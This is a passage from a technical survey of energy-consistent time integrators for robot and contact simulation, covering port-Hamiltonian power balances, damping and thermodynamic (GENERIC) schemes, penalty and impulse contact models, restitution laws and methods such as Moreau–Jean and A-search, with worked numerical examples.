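Their scheme splits the system's motion without the input into a part along the discrete gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Only the part along the gradient changes the stored energy, so the scheme chooses that part to satisfy the power balance. The simplest version takes the perpendicular part from the midpoint rule.

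One example is the proportional-integral controller, a common industrial controller whose output is $y = k_Iz + k_Pu$, where $z$ is the accumulated input. With $\tfrac12k_Iz^2$ as its stored energy, the balance is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac12k_Iz^2\right) = yu - k_Pu^2.$$

This controller acts like a spring and damper if its input is a velocity and its output is a resisting force. The other tests were a driven, damped pendulum, an optimal control problem and an artificial one-variable system. In all four tests, the error in the discrete power balance was close to machine precision and the method had order 2.

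The scheme requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs and an invertible matrix built from the supply rate. It also requires a nonlinear solve, even for linear systems. It breaks down if the discrete gradient is zero, as for a pendulum that stays at rest, but Karsai and Schulze report that this caused no difficulty in their experiments.

### What the balance leaves out

All these methods need a formula or program for the stored energy. A model that supplies only accelerations, such as a neural network trained on recorded motion, does not provide one. If the energy function omits some of the stored energy, such as the elastic energy in a gearbox, the balance can be exact for the modelled energy and still wrong for the machine. Dissipated energy also drops out of the modelled total unless the model includes heat.

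The motor is a larger gap when an optimizer searches the simulator, because the balance records the energy supplied by the external input $u$ but does not limit it. A controller can therefore apply an enormous force and produce a leap that satisfies the discrete power balance exactly. A force limit restricts the power at a given speed, but not the total energy over a long run.

A more detailed motor model moves the energy source back to the voltage supply. *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations* includes a synchronous machine that stores magnetic energy in its windings and kinetic energy in its rotor. It loses energy through resistance and friction, and its ports are the shaft and the electrical terminals. The voltage supply can still deliver unlimited energy. To limit the total, the modeller has to include the energy of a battery with a finite charge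 in the stored energy and solve for the battery's state together with the rest of the robot.

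## Damping, heat and integrators that obey both laws of thermodynamics

A damped machine can still gain energy in a simulation. For a unit mass on a spring with natural frequency $\omega$ and drag force $-\gamma p$, each explicit Euler step of size $h$ multiplies areas in the position-momentum plane by $1 - \gamma h + h^2\omega^2$, so the oscillation grows whenever $h > \gamma/\omega^2$. With $\omega = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this happens at any step size above 0.01.

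Friction shrinks areas, so symplectic steps and their modified Hamiltonians no longer apply. But for this drag, the areas shrink by a simple law that an integrator can reproduce exactly.

### Shrinking areas at the right rate

The drag $-\gamma p$ reduces every momentum at the same relative rate, so after a time $t$ any patch of states has $e^{-\gamma t}$ times its original area. Mathematicians call a map conformally symplectic if it multiplies all such areas by one constant factor. A splitting of the motion produces one:

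1. Multiply the momentum by $e^{-\gamma h/2}$, which solves the damping alone exactly for half a step.
2. Take an ordinary Störmer–Verlet step without damping.
3. Multiply the momentum by $e^{-\gamma h/2}$ again.

The middle step preserves area, so the whole step multiplies it by $e^{-\gamma h}$, whatever the step size.

For the spring, this also makes the decay rate exact. One step is a linear map, and the product of its two eigenvalues is the area factor. While the simulated mass oscillates, the eigenvalues are a complex conjugate pair, so each has size $e^{-\gamma h/2}$. The swings therefore shrink as $e^{-\gamma t/2}$, as they do for a real, lightly damped spring, and the only error is in their timing.

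The exact area law holds only if $\gamma$ is the same for every momentum. If two masses joined by a spring drift through space, the drag $-\gamma p$ slows both their shared drift and their vibration, whereas a damper between them affects only the vibration. Dampers in a robot's joints also act between connected bodies, so the law does not apply to them.

### Slimplectic integrators

Tsang, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *"Slimplectic" Integrators*, extended variational integrators to general drag laws. They give each position two copies, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and use the Lagrangian

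$$L(q_1,\dot q_1) - L(q_2,\dot q_2) + K,$$

where $K$ couples the copies and vanishes when they are equal. After differentiating the action, one sets the copies equal again. The terms in $L$ give the frictionless motion, and $K$ gives the drag. For a spring with drag $-\lambda\dot q$, $K$ is $-\lambda$ times the average velocity of the copies times the difference of their positions.

Discretizing this action gives methods of any even order. As in other variational integrators with friction, the momentum associated with a symmetry changes only by the modelled loss. The methods have no exact energy balance, but the energy error stayed bounded in most of the tests. The second-order method is leapfrog with a drag force added to the kicks. Astronomers were already using this method, and the derivation explains why it works.

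Tsang and colleagues tested a spring with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and $h = 0.1$, in units where the mass and stiffness are 1. After about 100,000 steps, the second-order slimplectic method had nearly the right amplitude but a visible phase error, while a second-order Runge–Kutta method had diverged. With the fourth-order methods, the Runge–Kutta energy error grew roughly in proportion to time, but the slimplectic error did not. They also simulated two neutron stars spiralling together as they lost energy to gravitational waves, and all the methods failed once the orbital period had shrunk to about one time step.

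### Contact geometry and the action variable

Contact geometry, which has nothing to do with bodies touching, treats damping by adding one variable to the state. In lectures of 1930, Herglotz let the Lagrangian depend on the action $z$ that has accumulated so far. If $H_0$ is the mechanical energy and $H = H_0 + \gamma z$, the equations become

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H_0}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H_0}{\partial q} - \gamma p, \qquad \dot z = p\cdot\dot q - H_0 - \gamma z.$$

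The positions and momenta follow the same damped motion as before. The mechanical energy falls unevenly, but $H$ falls exactly as $e^{-\gamma t}$. For two neighbouring runs with differences $\delta q$ and $\delta z$, the contact form $\delta z - p\cdot\delta q$ shrinks by the same factor. A contact integrator reproduces this shrinkage at every step, which is a stronger property than the area law because it also involves $z$.

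With constant masses, splitting gives explicit methods that do this exactly. A robot arm's inertia depends on its joint angles, so its kinetic part has no such simple solution. Loera-Galeana, Mejía and colleagues (2026), in *A Projected Semiexplicit Integrator for Dissipative Systems with Configuration-Dependent Kinetic Energy*, proposed a method for this case in August 2026. It places the following step between two damping half-steps:

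1. Copy the state $(q,p)$ to a second pair $(x,y)$ and use the energy $H_0(q,y) + H_0(x,p)$.
2. Advance the two terms alternately. Under $H_0(q,y)$, $q$ and $y$ stay fixed while $p$ and $x$ change at constant rates, so the step is explicit. The other term works the same way.
3. The copies end slightly apart. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, solve for small opposite corrections to the starting copies that close it, then average the copies.

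A separate formula updates $z$. Loera-Galeana and colleagues credit the arrangement of the damping half-steps to Modin and Söderlind (2011) and a proof of its area law to França and colleagues (2020).

Their theorem is weaker than the one for exact contact integrators. With constant friction and an exact solve in step 3, areas shrink by exactly $e^{-\gamma h}$, but the contact form can have an error of up to a multiple of $h^3$ per step. They point out that any smooth, symmetric second-order method, including the implicit midpoint rule, satisfies the same bound. On a damped double pendulum, the midpoint rule's accumulated error in the contact form was about 27 times smaller than the new method's.

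The method conserves energy better over long runs. In a frictionless stress test, a particle circled quickly on a doughnut-shaped surface for 1,000 time units. The table gives the largest relative energy error.

| Method | $h = 0.08$ | $h = 0.05$ | $h = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.0010 | 0.00037 | 0.000014 |
| Same, without the corrections | 66 | 0.044 | 0.000014 |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.0017 | 0.00069 | 0.000028 |
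| RK4 | 0.13 | 0.026 | 0.0000094 |

The corrections matter at large steps, but the gain over the midpoint rule is only a factor of about two. When the solver is active, a step also needs 49 gradient evaluations, compared with 30 for the midpoint rule. At small steps the gap is within the tolerance, and 9 evaluations are enough.

The doughnut also allows an exact explicit contact splitting. With a step of 0.0025, that splitting required less computation than the new method at 0.05, and its energy error was 33 times smaller. The new method is more useful for the double pendulum, whose kinetic energy cannot be split so easily. The only explicit contact method the team could build for it was far too inaccurate. An implicit contact method preserved the contact form exactly, but its position and momentum errors were about twice the new method's. All these systems are small, so the tests don't show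 how the method would perform on a robot with dozens of joints.

### Keeping the heat in the account

Friction in a real machine turns mechanical energy into heat. Under the first law of thermodynamics, the total energy of an isolated system, including heat, stays constant. When a body warms slowly, its entropy rises by the heat it receives divided by its absolute temperature. Under the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, so the heat from friction cannot all turn back into motion.

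GENERIC, short for "general equation for the nonequilibrium reversible-irreversible coupling", builds both laws into the equations of motion. Mathematicians call the same structure metriplectic. With $E$ for the total energy and $S$ for the total entropy,

$$\dot z = L\nabla E + M\nabla S, \qquad L\nabla S = 0, \qquad M\nabla E = 0.$$

Here $z$ is the whole state, not the action. The antisymmetric matrix $L$ describes the reversible motion, as $J$ does in Hamilton's equations. The symmetric matrix $M$ describes friction and heat flow, and satisfies $a\cdot Ma \ge 0$ for every vector $a$. By the chain rule,

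$$\begin{aligned}\dot E &= \nabla E\cdot L\nabla E + (M\nabla E)\cdot\nabla S = 0,\\ \dot S &= -(L\nabla S)\cdot\nabla E + \nabla S\cdot M\nabla S \ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The condition on $M$ keeps friction from changing the total energy, and the condition on $L$ keeps the reversible motion from changing the entropy.

Two masses on a line are joined by a spring and a damper of strength $c$ that warm up together. The masses have relative velocity $w = v_1 - v_2$, the elastic energy is $W$, the thermal energy at entropy $s$ is $u(s)$, and the temperature is $\theta = u'(s)$. The damper exerts forces $\mp cw$ on the masses and produces heat at a rate $cw^2$, so $\dot s = cw^2/\theta$.

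To write this in GENERIC form, let $a$ have the entries $1$, $-1$ and $-w/\theta$ for $p_1$, $p_2$ and $s$, and zeros for the positions. The matrix $M = c\theta\,aa^{\mathsf T}$ then gives these damping forces and this heating. The energy gradient has the entries $v_1$, $v_2$ and $\theta$ for the same variables, so $a\cdot\nabla E = w - w = 0$, as required.

Suppose each mass is 1 kg and the masses start at the spring's rest length, moving apart at 2 m/s relative to each other. Their relative motion has 1 joule of kinetic energy. If the spring and damper have a combined heat capacity of 10 J/K and start at 300 K, this energy warms them by 0.1 K by the time the vibration has died down. The common drift of the masses does not change.

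### The same two laws over a finite step

In *Thermodynamically consistent time‐stepping algorithms for non‐linear thermomechanical systems*, Romero (2009) began a family of integrators that obey both laws at every step. Kern, Romero and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Assessment of Variational Integrators for Thermomechanical Problems*, give the general form, which uses discrete gradients of both the energy and the entropy:

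$$z' - z = h\,L\,\overline\nabla E + h\,M\,\overline\nabla S, \qquad L\,\overline\nabla S = 0, \qquad M\,\overline\nabla E = 0.$$

The proof is the same as before, with differences in place of derivatives. It works only if the two conditions hold for the discrete gradients. If $M$ cancels the ordinary gradient of $E$ but not the discrete one, the energy changes by $h\,\overline\nabla E\cdot M\,\overline\nabla S$ at each step. If $L$ does not cancel $\overline\nabla S$, the reversible motion can decrease entropy.

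For the two masses, the integrator uses the difference quotient $\theta^* = (u'-u)/(s'-s)$ as the temperature. If $\bar w$ is the average relative velocity over the step, the entropy rises by $hc\bar w^2/\theta^*$, so the thermal energy rises by $hc\bar w^2$, which is exactly the mechanical energy that the damper removes.

Using the temperature at the start of the step instead breaks the first law. The damper warms during the step, so the entropy increase calculated from the starting temperature corresponds to more heat than the damper dissipated. The error is small, about 1/6,000 of a joule if the damper dissipates 1 joule in one step, but it always adds energy.

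These methods solve for the mechanical and thermal variables together. Staggered versions solve for them one after the other and still obey both laws, but are only first-order accurate. If entropy is a state variable, the condition on $L$ holds automatically. Later versions instead use temperature, which suits many material models better.

García Orden and Romero, in *Energy-Entropy-Momentum integration of discrete thermo-visco-elastic dynamics*, developed such a method for a more realistic spring and damper whose elastic and viscous behaviour depends on temperature. The damper also loses heat to surroundings at a fixed temperature $\theta_r$, at a rate $\kappa(\theta-\theta_r)$. Its own entropy can then fall as it cools, but the surroundings gain more than it loses. The heat flow produces entropy at a net rate of

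$$\frac{\kappa(\theta-\theta_r)^2}{\theta\,\theta_r},$$

which is never negative. The scheme has the same balance with $\theta^*$ in place of $\theta$. It also conserves linear and angular momentum, and García Orden and Romero report that it allows larger steps than comparable implicit methods without artificial damping. They suggest using it for the shock absorbers of vehicles on rough ground.

### GENERIC integrators with a modified energy

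The Ge–Marsden theorem implies that an integrator that conserves energy exactly usually can't treat the reversible motion symplectically. Öttinger's review *GENERIC* (2018) instead defines GENERIC integrators by analogy with symplectic ones. Each step follows the exact motion of a nearby GENERIC system with a modified energy $\tilde E$ and a modified friction matrix $\tilde M$, which must satisfy $\tilde M\nabla\tilde E = 0$. The entropy still never falls, but the integrator conserves $\tilde E$ instead of the original energy $E$.

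Constructing such an integrator generally requires an exact solution of the system. Shang and Öttinger (2018) therefore approximate one in *Structure-preserving integrators for dissipative systems based on reversible-irreversible splitting*. They start with the conformally symplectic splitting for drag $-\gamma p$ and add the heat from each damping half-step to a bath at constant temperature.

The two parts of this splitting do not quite fit together. Störmer–Verlet nearly conserves a modified energy, whereas the damping steps balance the heat against the true energy. Shang and Öttinger correct this by multiplying the damping rate by

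$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{h^2U''(q)}{6m}$$

and adjusting the heat to match. Friction then conserves the modified energy up to its $h^2$ term. The method remains explicit, with one force calculation per step.

They tested both versions on a damped spring with mass, stiffness and bath temperature all equal to 1, and $\gamma = 0.01$. The mass started from rest at $q = 2$, with an energy of 2, and each run lasted 200 time units, long enough for the swings to shrink to about 37% of their initial size. Time steps ranged from 0.0094 to about 0.5. They compared both versions with a third-order Runge–Kutta method (RK3), which needs three force calculations per step, and the average vector field method, which is the midpoint rule for this spring. The damping rates below for $h = 0.5$ follow from the methods' formulas.

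| Method | Damping rate (true value 0.0100) | Total energy, including heat |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 0.0100 | Fluctuates |
| Splitting with $\alpha$ | 0.0104 | Fluctuates less |
| Average vector field | 0.0094 | Exact |
| RK3 | 0.0197 | Falls |

RK3 nearly doubled the damping at this step size, and roughly half of the energy that left the spring never appeared as heat. RK3 was more accurate than the splitting methods only at small steps. The correction $\alpha$ made the entropy about ten times more accurate but introduced a slight error in the damping rate. The average vector field method computed entropy slightly more accurately than the plain splitting, but less accurately than the corrected splitting.

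Shang and Öttinger also simulated two gas containers that exchange heat and volume through a moving wall. Here the gas pressure depends on entropy, so the heat affects the motion. The corrected splitting was again more accurate than the plain one. It also outperformed the average vector field method, which lost its exact energy conservation because the program had to approximate an integral. Shang and Öttinger did not test Gonzalez's discrete gradient, which needs no such integral.

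### What a robot simulator would need

Friction in a robot simulator normally just removes energy, as in the discrete power balance of Karsai and Schulze. In a full thermodynamic model, every damper, gearbox and motor would need a temperature or entropy, a heat capacity, and rules for heat flow to neighbouring parts and the air. The model would also have to account for heat from sliding contacts, and the integrator would have to update all these variables consistently with the motion.

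If temperature does not affect the forces, none of this changes the robot's movement. In the damped spring, for example, entropy does not affect the position or momentum. A simulator could then keep a running total of the energy that friction removes at each joint. Adding this total to the stored energy and subtracting the work supplied should give a constant, and any change would indicate an integration error. The full equations are needed when heat affects the motion, for example by softening a shock absorber or raising a motor's resistance.

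Once heat can affect the motion, conserving total energy is not enough to stop an optimizer from exploiting the simulator. In the two-mass example, the spring and damper contain about 3,000 joules of thermal energy at 300 K, enough to lift both masses 150 metres. A scheme that obeyed only the first law could let a controller turn that heat into motion while still conserving total energy exactly.

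## Energy gained in contact, and contact schemes that prevent it

A floor exerts no force until a body touches it. Most simulators step past the moment of contact, so the contact force first appears when the body is already below the surface. This delay can add energy even with integrators that handle smooth forces well.

### A bounce off a stiff spring

Penalty contact models a surface as a stiff spring, of stiffness $k$, that pushes overlapping bodies apart. If a body of mass $m$ approaching at speed $v$ ends one time step just short of the surface, no force acts on it during the next step, of length $h$, and it can end that step at a depth of up to $vh$. The spring then holds up to $\tfrac12k(vh)^2$ of energy, although the body has done no work against it. This energy is at most $kh^2/m = (h\omega)^2$ times the body's kinetic energy, whatever the speed.

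With $m = 0.1$ kg, $k = 10^5$ N/m and $h = 1$ ms, $h\omega$ is exactly 1, so the energy stored in the contact spring without a matching loss of kinetic energy can equal the body's whole kinetic energy, which is 0.05 J at 1 m/s. Suppose the first detected overlap is 0.8 mm deep. Each step of semi-implicit Euler then changes the velocity by 1 m/s for every millimetre of depth.

| Step | Depth (mm) | Velocity (m/s) | Total energy (J) |
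|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | outside | 1.0 | 0.050 |
| Entry | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.034 |
| 3 (exit) | outside | −1.0 | 0.050 |

The entry adds 0.032 J, but the next two steps remove more than that. The exit then adds energy again. The spring holds only 0.002 J by then, but its force is applied for the whole step even though the body leaves it partway through. This raises the kinetic energy by 0.018 J. The errors cancel exactly for every entry depth, because at $h\omega = 1$ half a simulated oscillation takes exactly three steps.

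This cancellation is a coincidence. If the spring is three times as stiff, half an oscillation takes one and a half steps, and the exit speed depends on the entry depth. A body first detected just below the surface feels almost no force and sinks another millimetre. The next push changes its velocity from 1 to −2 m/s, so it leaves with four times its original energy. A body first detected at a depth of 0.5 mm leaves at only 0.5 m/s. Averaged over all entry depths, a bounce raises the energy by 75%. A stability check on the spring would not reveal the problem, because an ordinary two-sided spring would still be stable at $h\omega \approx 1.73$, below the limit of 2.

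The choice of integrator affects the rebound speed as much as the stiffness does. At the original stiffness, the body rebounds at 4 m/s with explicit Euler and at 0.25 m/s with implicit Euler, again for every entry depth.

### Virtual walls and the passivity observer

Haptic devices, which are motorized handles that let a user feel simulated objects, have the same problem in hardware. When the user touches a simulated wall, the computer reads the handle's position once per sampling period $T$ and holds the wall's force constant until the next reading. The hand therefore enters the wall before the force appears and still feels a push after leaving it.

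Colgate and Schenkel (1997), in *Passivity of a Class of Sampled-Data Systems*, give the condition under which such a wall cannot supply net energy:

$$b > \frac{KT}{2} + |B|.$$

Here $b$ is the physical damping of the device, $K$ is the wall's stiffness and $B$ is the strength of a damper simulated in the wall. The term $KT/2$ is the damping that a sampled spring requires, as derived earlier for a digital controller. The simulated damper adds to the requirement because it estimates velocity from past positions, so its force arrives late.

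Designing for the worst case makes walls feel soft. Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Interfaces*, measure the energy instead. Their passivity observer keeps a running total

$$E_n = T\sum_{k=0}^n F_kv_k,$$

where $F_k$ is the force with which the hand pushes on the wall and $v_k$ is its velocity into the wall. If the total becomes negative, the wall has given out more energy than it received. A controller then adds just enough damping to remove the excess.

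A simulator could run such an observer at every contact. If the force is constant over each step, the energy total is exact when each step adds the force times the actual displacement. But the observer only limits the running total, so a contact that has absorbed a lot of energy can later return it in one unphysical kick before the total reaches zero. A damper also cannot remove energy from a body that is hardly moving.

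### Restitution laws and the energy from friction

A rigid-body simulator can replace the spring with an instantaneous impulse. It then needs a restitution law to fix how strongly the bodies rebound. For a coefficient $e$ between 0 and 1, three definitions are common:

- **Newton:** the separation speed is $e$ times the approach speed.
- **Poisson:** the impulse while the bodies separate is $e$ times the impulse while they compress.
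- **Stronge:** the work that the normal force returns during separation is $e^2$ times the work it absorbs during compression.

The three agree for a single contact without friction, but they can give very different results with friction because an impulse straight up from the floor may also push the contact point sideways.

Kane and Levinson showed that Newton's restitution law can then create energy, using a double pendulum whose lower end hits a rough floor. For example, the pendulum might have two uniform 1 kg rods, each 1 m long, at 20° and 30° from the vertical and swinging back towards it at 1 and 2 rad/s. The tip moves down at 1.34 m/s and slides inwards at 2.67 m/s, and the rods have 2.32 J of kinetic energy. The coefficients of restitution and friction are both 0.5.

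Newton's restitution law requires the tip to leave the floor at 0.67 m/s. If friction also stops the slide, the equations of motion give an upward impulse of 5.68 N s and an inward friction impulse of 2.45 N s. Coulomb's law allows this, since friction can supply up to half the upward impulse. The work done by an impulse is its size times the average of the velocities before and after, taken along its direction:

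$$\begin{aligned}\text{upward impulse:}\quad & 5.68\times\tfrac12(-1.34+0.67) = -1.91\ \text{J},\\ \text{friction:}\quad & 2.45\times\tfrac12(2.67+0) = +3.27\ \text{J}.\end{aligned}$$

The energy rises from 2.32 to 3.68 J. The friction impulse points in the direction the tip was already sliding, so friction does positive work.

In a real impact, friction opposes the slide at each moment. As the impulse builds up, friction first pushes the tip outwards and stops its inward slide. The floor's upward push then drives the tip outwards, and friction reverses. Under Stronge's law, the tip leaves at 0.44 m/s after an upward impulse of only 1.18 N s, and the energy falls to 1.28 J. Stronge's law cannot add energy to such an impact, because the normal force never returns more work than it absorbed and friction removes energy throughout. Under Poisson's law, the normal force can return more work than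 it absorbed if the slide stops during the impact.

### Several impacts at once

In Newton's cradle, a moving ball strikes a row of touching balls and only the last one flies off. Suppose there are three equal balls and the first arrives at speed 1. A simultaneous solver finds all the impulses together and requires each pair to separate at no less than its approach speed. The last two balls touch but do not approach each other, so the solver can leave them moving together, with final velocities of $-\tfrac13$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac23$ for the three balls. These velocities conserve momentum and energy but do not match the real cradle. A sequential solver handles one pair at a time and gives the correct velocities of 0, 0 and 1.

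The sequential solver also fails in a case Bernoulli studied, in which one ball strikes two others at the same instant, with the lines from its centre to theirs at 30° on either side of its path. By symmetry, the struck balls should leave at equal speeds, but a sequential solver gives more speed to the ball in whichever pair it treats first. In *Reflections on Simultaneous Impact*, Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared these approaches with a Jacobi solver, which computes every impulse from the original velocities and then applies them all. The table shows the calculations for both cases with perfectly elastic balls.

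| Method | Cradle: final velocities | Bernoulli: speeds of struck balls | Bernoulli: energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | −0.33, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.69 | Conserved |
| Sequential | 0, 0, 1 | 0.87, 0.43 | Conserved |
| Jacobi | 0, 0, 1 | 0.87, 0.87 | Rises by 75% |
| Generalized reflections | 0, 0, 1 | 0.69, 0.69 | Conserved |

Smith and colleagues propose generalized reflections, a method that combines the simultaneous and sequential approaches. It selects only the contacts whose bodies are approaching, solves those simultaneously, and then checks all the contacts again. In the cradle, the first pass moves the second ball and the next pass moves the third. In Bernoulli's problem, the bodies at both contacts are approaching, so one simultaneous solve is enough.

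Sequential solvers also have trouble with inelastic impacts. If three balls collide with no rebound, each pass only halves the remaining approach speed, so the passes never end. The same happens with three balls whenever the coefficient of restitution $e$ is below about 0.07, and this threshold approaches 1 as the row gets longer. Smith and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a fully elastic result and a fully inelastic one, then mixing the two sets of velocities in the ratio $e$ to $1-e$. Kinetic energy is a convex function of velocity, so the mixture never has more energy than the elastic result. They add friction in a separate solve that can only remove energy.

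Their simulator applies the impulses before the bodies overlap, so it never has to push them apart. Between impacts, it uses the energy-conserving Moser–Veselov scheme. In three tests lasting 500 seconds, with cubes, a knot and two rabbits, the Jacobi solver's energy exceeded the plotted range. The other two solvers kept energy constant, but only generalized reflections also preserved the symmetry of the starting positions.

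The method can be slow in dense piles. When a million balls were dropped into a drum, handling impacts took an average of 138 seconds per time step, compared with 1.7 seconds when the same number of balls moved like a gas. One step of the drop can also need many passes, up to 11,181. Vouga, Smith and colleagues (2017) later worked out exactly when conservative methods of this kind fail to finish, and how to modify them so that they always finish.

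### When unequal coefficients add energy

A simulated robot may have rubber feet and steel hands, with a different restitution coefficient at each contact. Acary (2015), in *Energy conservation and dissipation properties of time-integration methods for nonsmooth elastodynamics*, shows that this is safe for frictionless contacts under Newton's restitution law. Let $U_i^- \le 0$ be the relative velocity at contact $i$ before the impact, and $P_i \ge 0$ its impulse. In a simultaneous solution, every contact with a nonzero impulse separates at exactly $-e_iU_i^-$, so the energy changes by

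$$\frac12\sum_i(1-e_i)\,U_i^-P_i \;\le\; 0.$$

Each term is zero or negative, however different the coefficients are.

With friction, there is a similar guarantee if one coefficient $e$ applies at every contact, both along the surface and perpendicular to it. Collect all the relative velocities in $U$ and let $z = U^+ + eU^-$. The matrix $W$ converts impulses into velocity changes, so $U^+ - U^- = WP$. The energy change is then

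$$\frac{1}{1+e}\,z\cdot P - \frac{1-e}{2(1+e)}\,P\cdot WP.$$

The normal part of $z\cdot P$ is zero, and the sideways part is zero or negative because friction is directed against the sideways part of $z$. The last term can only remove energy. But using the same high coefficient in both directions makes a body that grips the floor bounce back sideways, which is realistic for a rubber ball but not for a robot's foot. The double pendulum's energy can rise because its coefficient is 0.5 perpendicular to the floor and zero along it.

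### Contact steps with a guaranteed energy balance

An impact law covers only a single instant, so a simulator also needs an energy balance over whole time steps. The integrators engineers usually use for elastic structures, such as the Newmark family, can become unstable during contact. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) traces modern time-stepping contact methods to work by Moreau in the 1980s and by Moreau and Jean in the 1990s.

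The Moreau–Jean scheme doesn't locate impacts within a step. It solves for the total impulse $P$ over the step instead of the force, which would become infinite as the step shrank. For an elastic structure with mass matrix $M$ and stiffness matrix $K$, one step is

$$\begin{aligned} M(v'-v) + hK\bigl[(1-\theta)q+\theta q'\bigr] &= GP,\\ q'-q &= h\bigl[(1-\theta)v+\theta v'\bigr]. \end{aligned}$$

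The matrix $G$ distributes the contact impulses over the structure, and $\theta$ sets the mix of old and new values. At each closed contact whose bodies are not separating, the solver requires

$$U'+eU\ge0,\qquad P\ge0,\qquad (U'+eU)\,P=0.$$

This is Newton's restitution law, with the addition that a contact can't pull.

With $\theta = \tfrac12$, the elastic part is the midpoint rule, which conserves quadratic energies. Multiplying the equation for $v'$ by the average velocity leaves only the contact's work,

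$$E'-E = \frac12\sum_i(1-e_i)\,U_iP_i \le 0.$$

The total energy therefore stays constant in perfectly elastic impacts and never rises in others, at any step size. By the same calculation, energy cannot rise for other values of $\theta$ if $\tfrac12 \le \theta \le 1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the largest coefficient of restitution in use. Implicit Euler, with $\theta = 1$, meets this condition only if $e = 0$.

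This proof assumes a linear structure, no friction and an exact solution of the contact conditions. The conditions act on velocities, so bodies can overlap by an amount proportional to the time step when a contact closes. Moving them apart afterwards changes their potential energy, and the energy balance does not include this change.

Other schemes relax some of these assumptions:

- **Nonlinear elastic bodies.** Laursen and Chawla (1997), in *Design of Energy Conserving Algorithms for Frictionless Dynamic Contact Problems*, extended energy-momentum methods to contact. A contact force can act only over a step in which the gap does not change, so it does no work. The scheme conserves energy exactly without friction but lets bodies overlap slightly. Acary reports that a later version removes the overlap by adding an artificial velocity, at the cost of oscillating contact velocities.
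- **Strict non-penetration.** According to Acary, Möller and Glocker combined discrete gradients with exact position conditions and proved energy conservation for elastic impacts. They could not extend the result to partly elastic ones, and their alternative for those relaxes the position conditions.
- **Friction.** Acary and Collins-Craft (2025), in *On the Moreau–Jean scheme with the Frémond impact law*, designed a scheme whose discrete energy balance covers Coulomb friction as well as impact. Frémond's law relates the impulse to the average of the velocities before and after the impact. This is the velocity that determines the impulse's work, so friction directed against it can only remove energy. In the double pendulum, the average slide is inwards, so friction would have to push outwards.

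Variational integrators can also handle impacts. In *Nonsmooth Lagrangian Mechanics and Variational Collision Integrators* (2003), Fetecau, Marsden, Ortiz and West add the time and place of each impact as unknowns in the discrete action. Making the action stationary with respect to the place conserves momentum along the surface. Making it stationary with respect to the time conserves the discrete energy across the impact. The scheme is symplectic for elastic, frictionless impacts. However, impacts are not smooth, so the theorem on exponentially long energy conservation does not apply.

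Locating every impact is also slow when there are many. Beker and colleagues note that methods that resolve individual impacts are more accurate than time-stepping but usually require much more computation, so they are less common in robotics.

Capobianco and co-authors have developed variational integrators for frictional contact that use Lobatto points. These methods reach a higher order of accuracy while the motion is smooth, but if an impact occurs at an unknown moment inside a step, the position error is proportional to the step size, whatever the method's order. As with other variational integrators, the derivation alone does not guarantee an energy balance when there is friction.

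### A-search: steering towards an energy target

*Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (You, Zheng and Li, 2026) presents A-search, an integrator for animating soft bodies. It starts from implicit Euler, which animators often use despite its artificial damping, and corrects the velocities to follow an energy target that the user sets.

Each step begins with an implicit Euler solve, which gives the new position $x'$ and a provisional velocity $w$. If $f$ is the force from elasticity and contact, the final velocity is

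$$v' = w + \alpha\,\frac hm\bigl[f(x)-f(x')\bigr].$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives implicit Euler, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the method that You and colleagues call A-1, which uses the old force to update the velocity. The kinetic energy is quadratic in $\alpha$, so the program can solve for the value that meets the target. The correction changes only the velocity, so it cannot push bodies into each other.

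A-1 handles very stiff walls well. The following calculation takes the stiffness to infinity. The body starts a distance $a$ from the wall, with $0<a<1$, and moves towards it at speed 1, in units where one step lasts one time unit.

| Step | Position | Velocity | Wall's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $-a$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| 1 | $0$ | $1$ | $1-a$ |
| 2 | $0$ | $a$ | $1$ |
| 3 | $0$ | $a-1$ | $a$ |
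| 4 | $a-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |

The body always leaves at its original speed, wherever it was when the step began. The trapezoidal rule conserves the energy of an ordinary spring, but with the same wall, the body leaves at anywhere from a third to three times its original speed.

A-1's energy still drifts slowly in other situations, so A-search adjusts $\alpha$ at every step. It limits $\alpha$ to between 0 and 1.1, so it can miss the target energy. Energy drops briefly during stiff collisions and returns over the following steps. In free fall, implicit Euler loses energy, and because the force does not change, the program cannot correct the loss until the next contact. The program handles friction in the implicit solve, leaves it out of the correction, and lowers the target energy by an estimate of the frictional loss.

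The whole scene also shares one value of $\alpha$, so energy lost by one body can reappear in another, as with projection onto the energy surface.

In one test, You and colleagues compared A-search with BDF2, a two-step implicit method that damps less than implicit Euler. An elastic cube hits a wall at 1 m/s and rebounds. The table gives the speed of the cube's centre of mass afterwards.

| Cube | Time step (s) | BDF2 | A-search | Value at very small steps |
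|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1/30 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 1/30 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Stiff | 1/30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stiff | 1/300 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

A-search is nearly perfect for the stiff cube at the largest step, but does worse when the step is ten times smaller, because the cube's vibrations resonate with the steps. For the medium cube, BDF2 is closer to the right speed than A-search. Meeting an energy target does not determine how the energy is split between rebound and vibration.

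A-search took 94 seconds to simulate ten seconds of a stiff bouncing ball at 120 steps per second. BDF2 took 37 seconds at the same step rate. At 600 steps per second, BDF2 took 214 seconds and still lost more energy than A-search did at 120.

### CENIC and DiffMJX: smaller steps where contact needs them

Some recent robotics work estimates the error of each step and shortens the step when the error is too large, rather than building a conservation law into the integrator. A body that would otherwise enter a stiff contact in one step then enters it over many small ones, which reduces the spring energy that appears without a matching loss of energy elsewhere.

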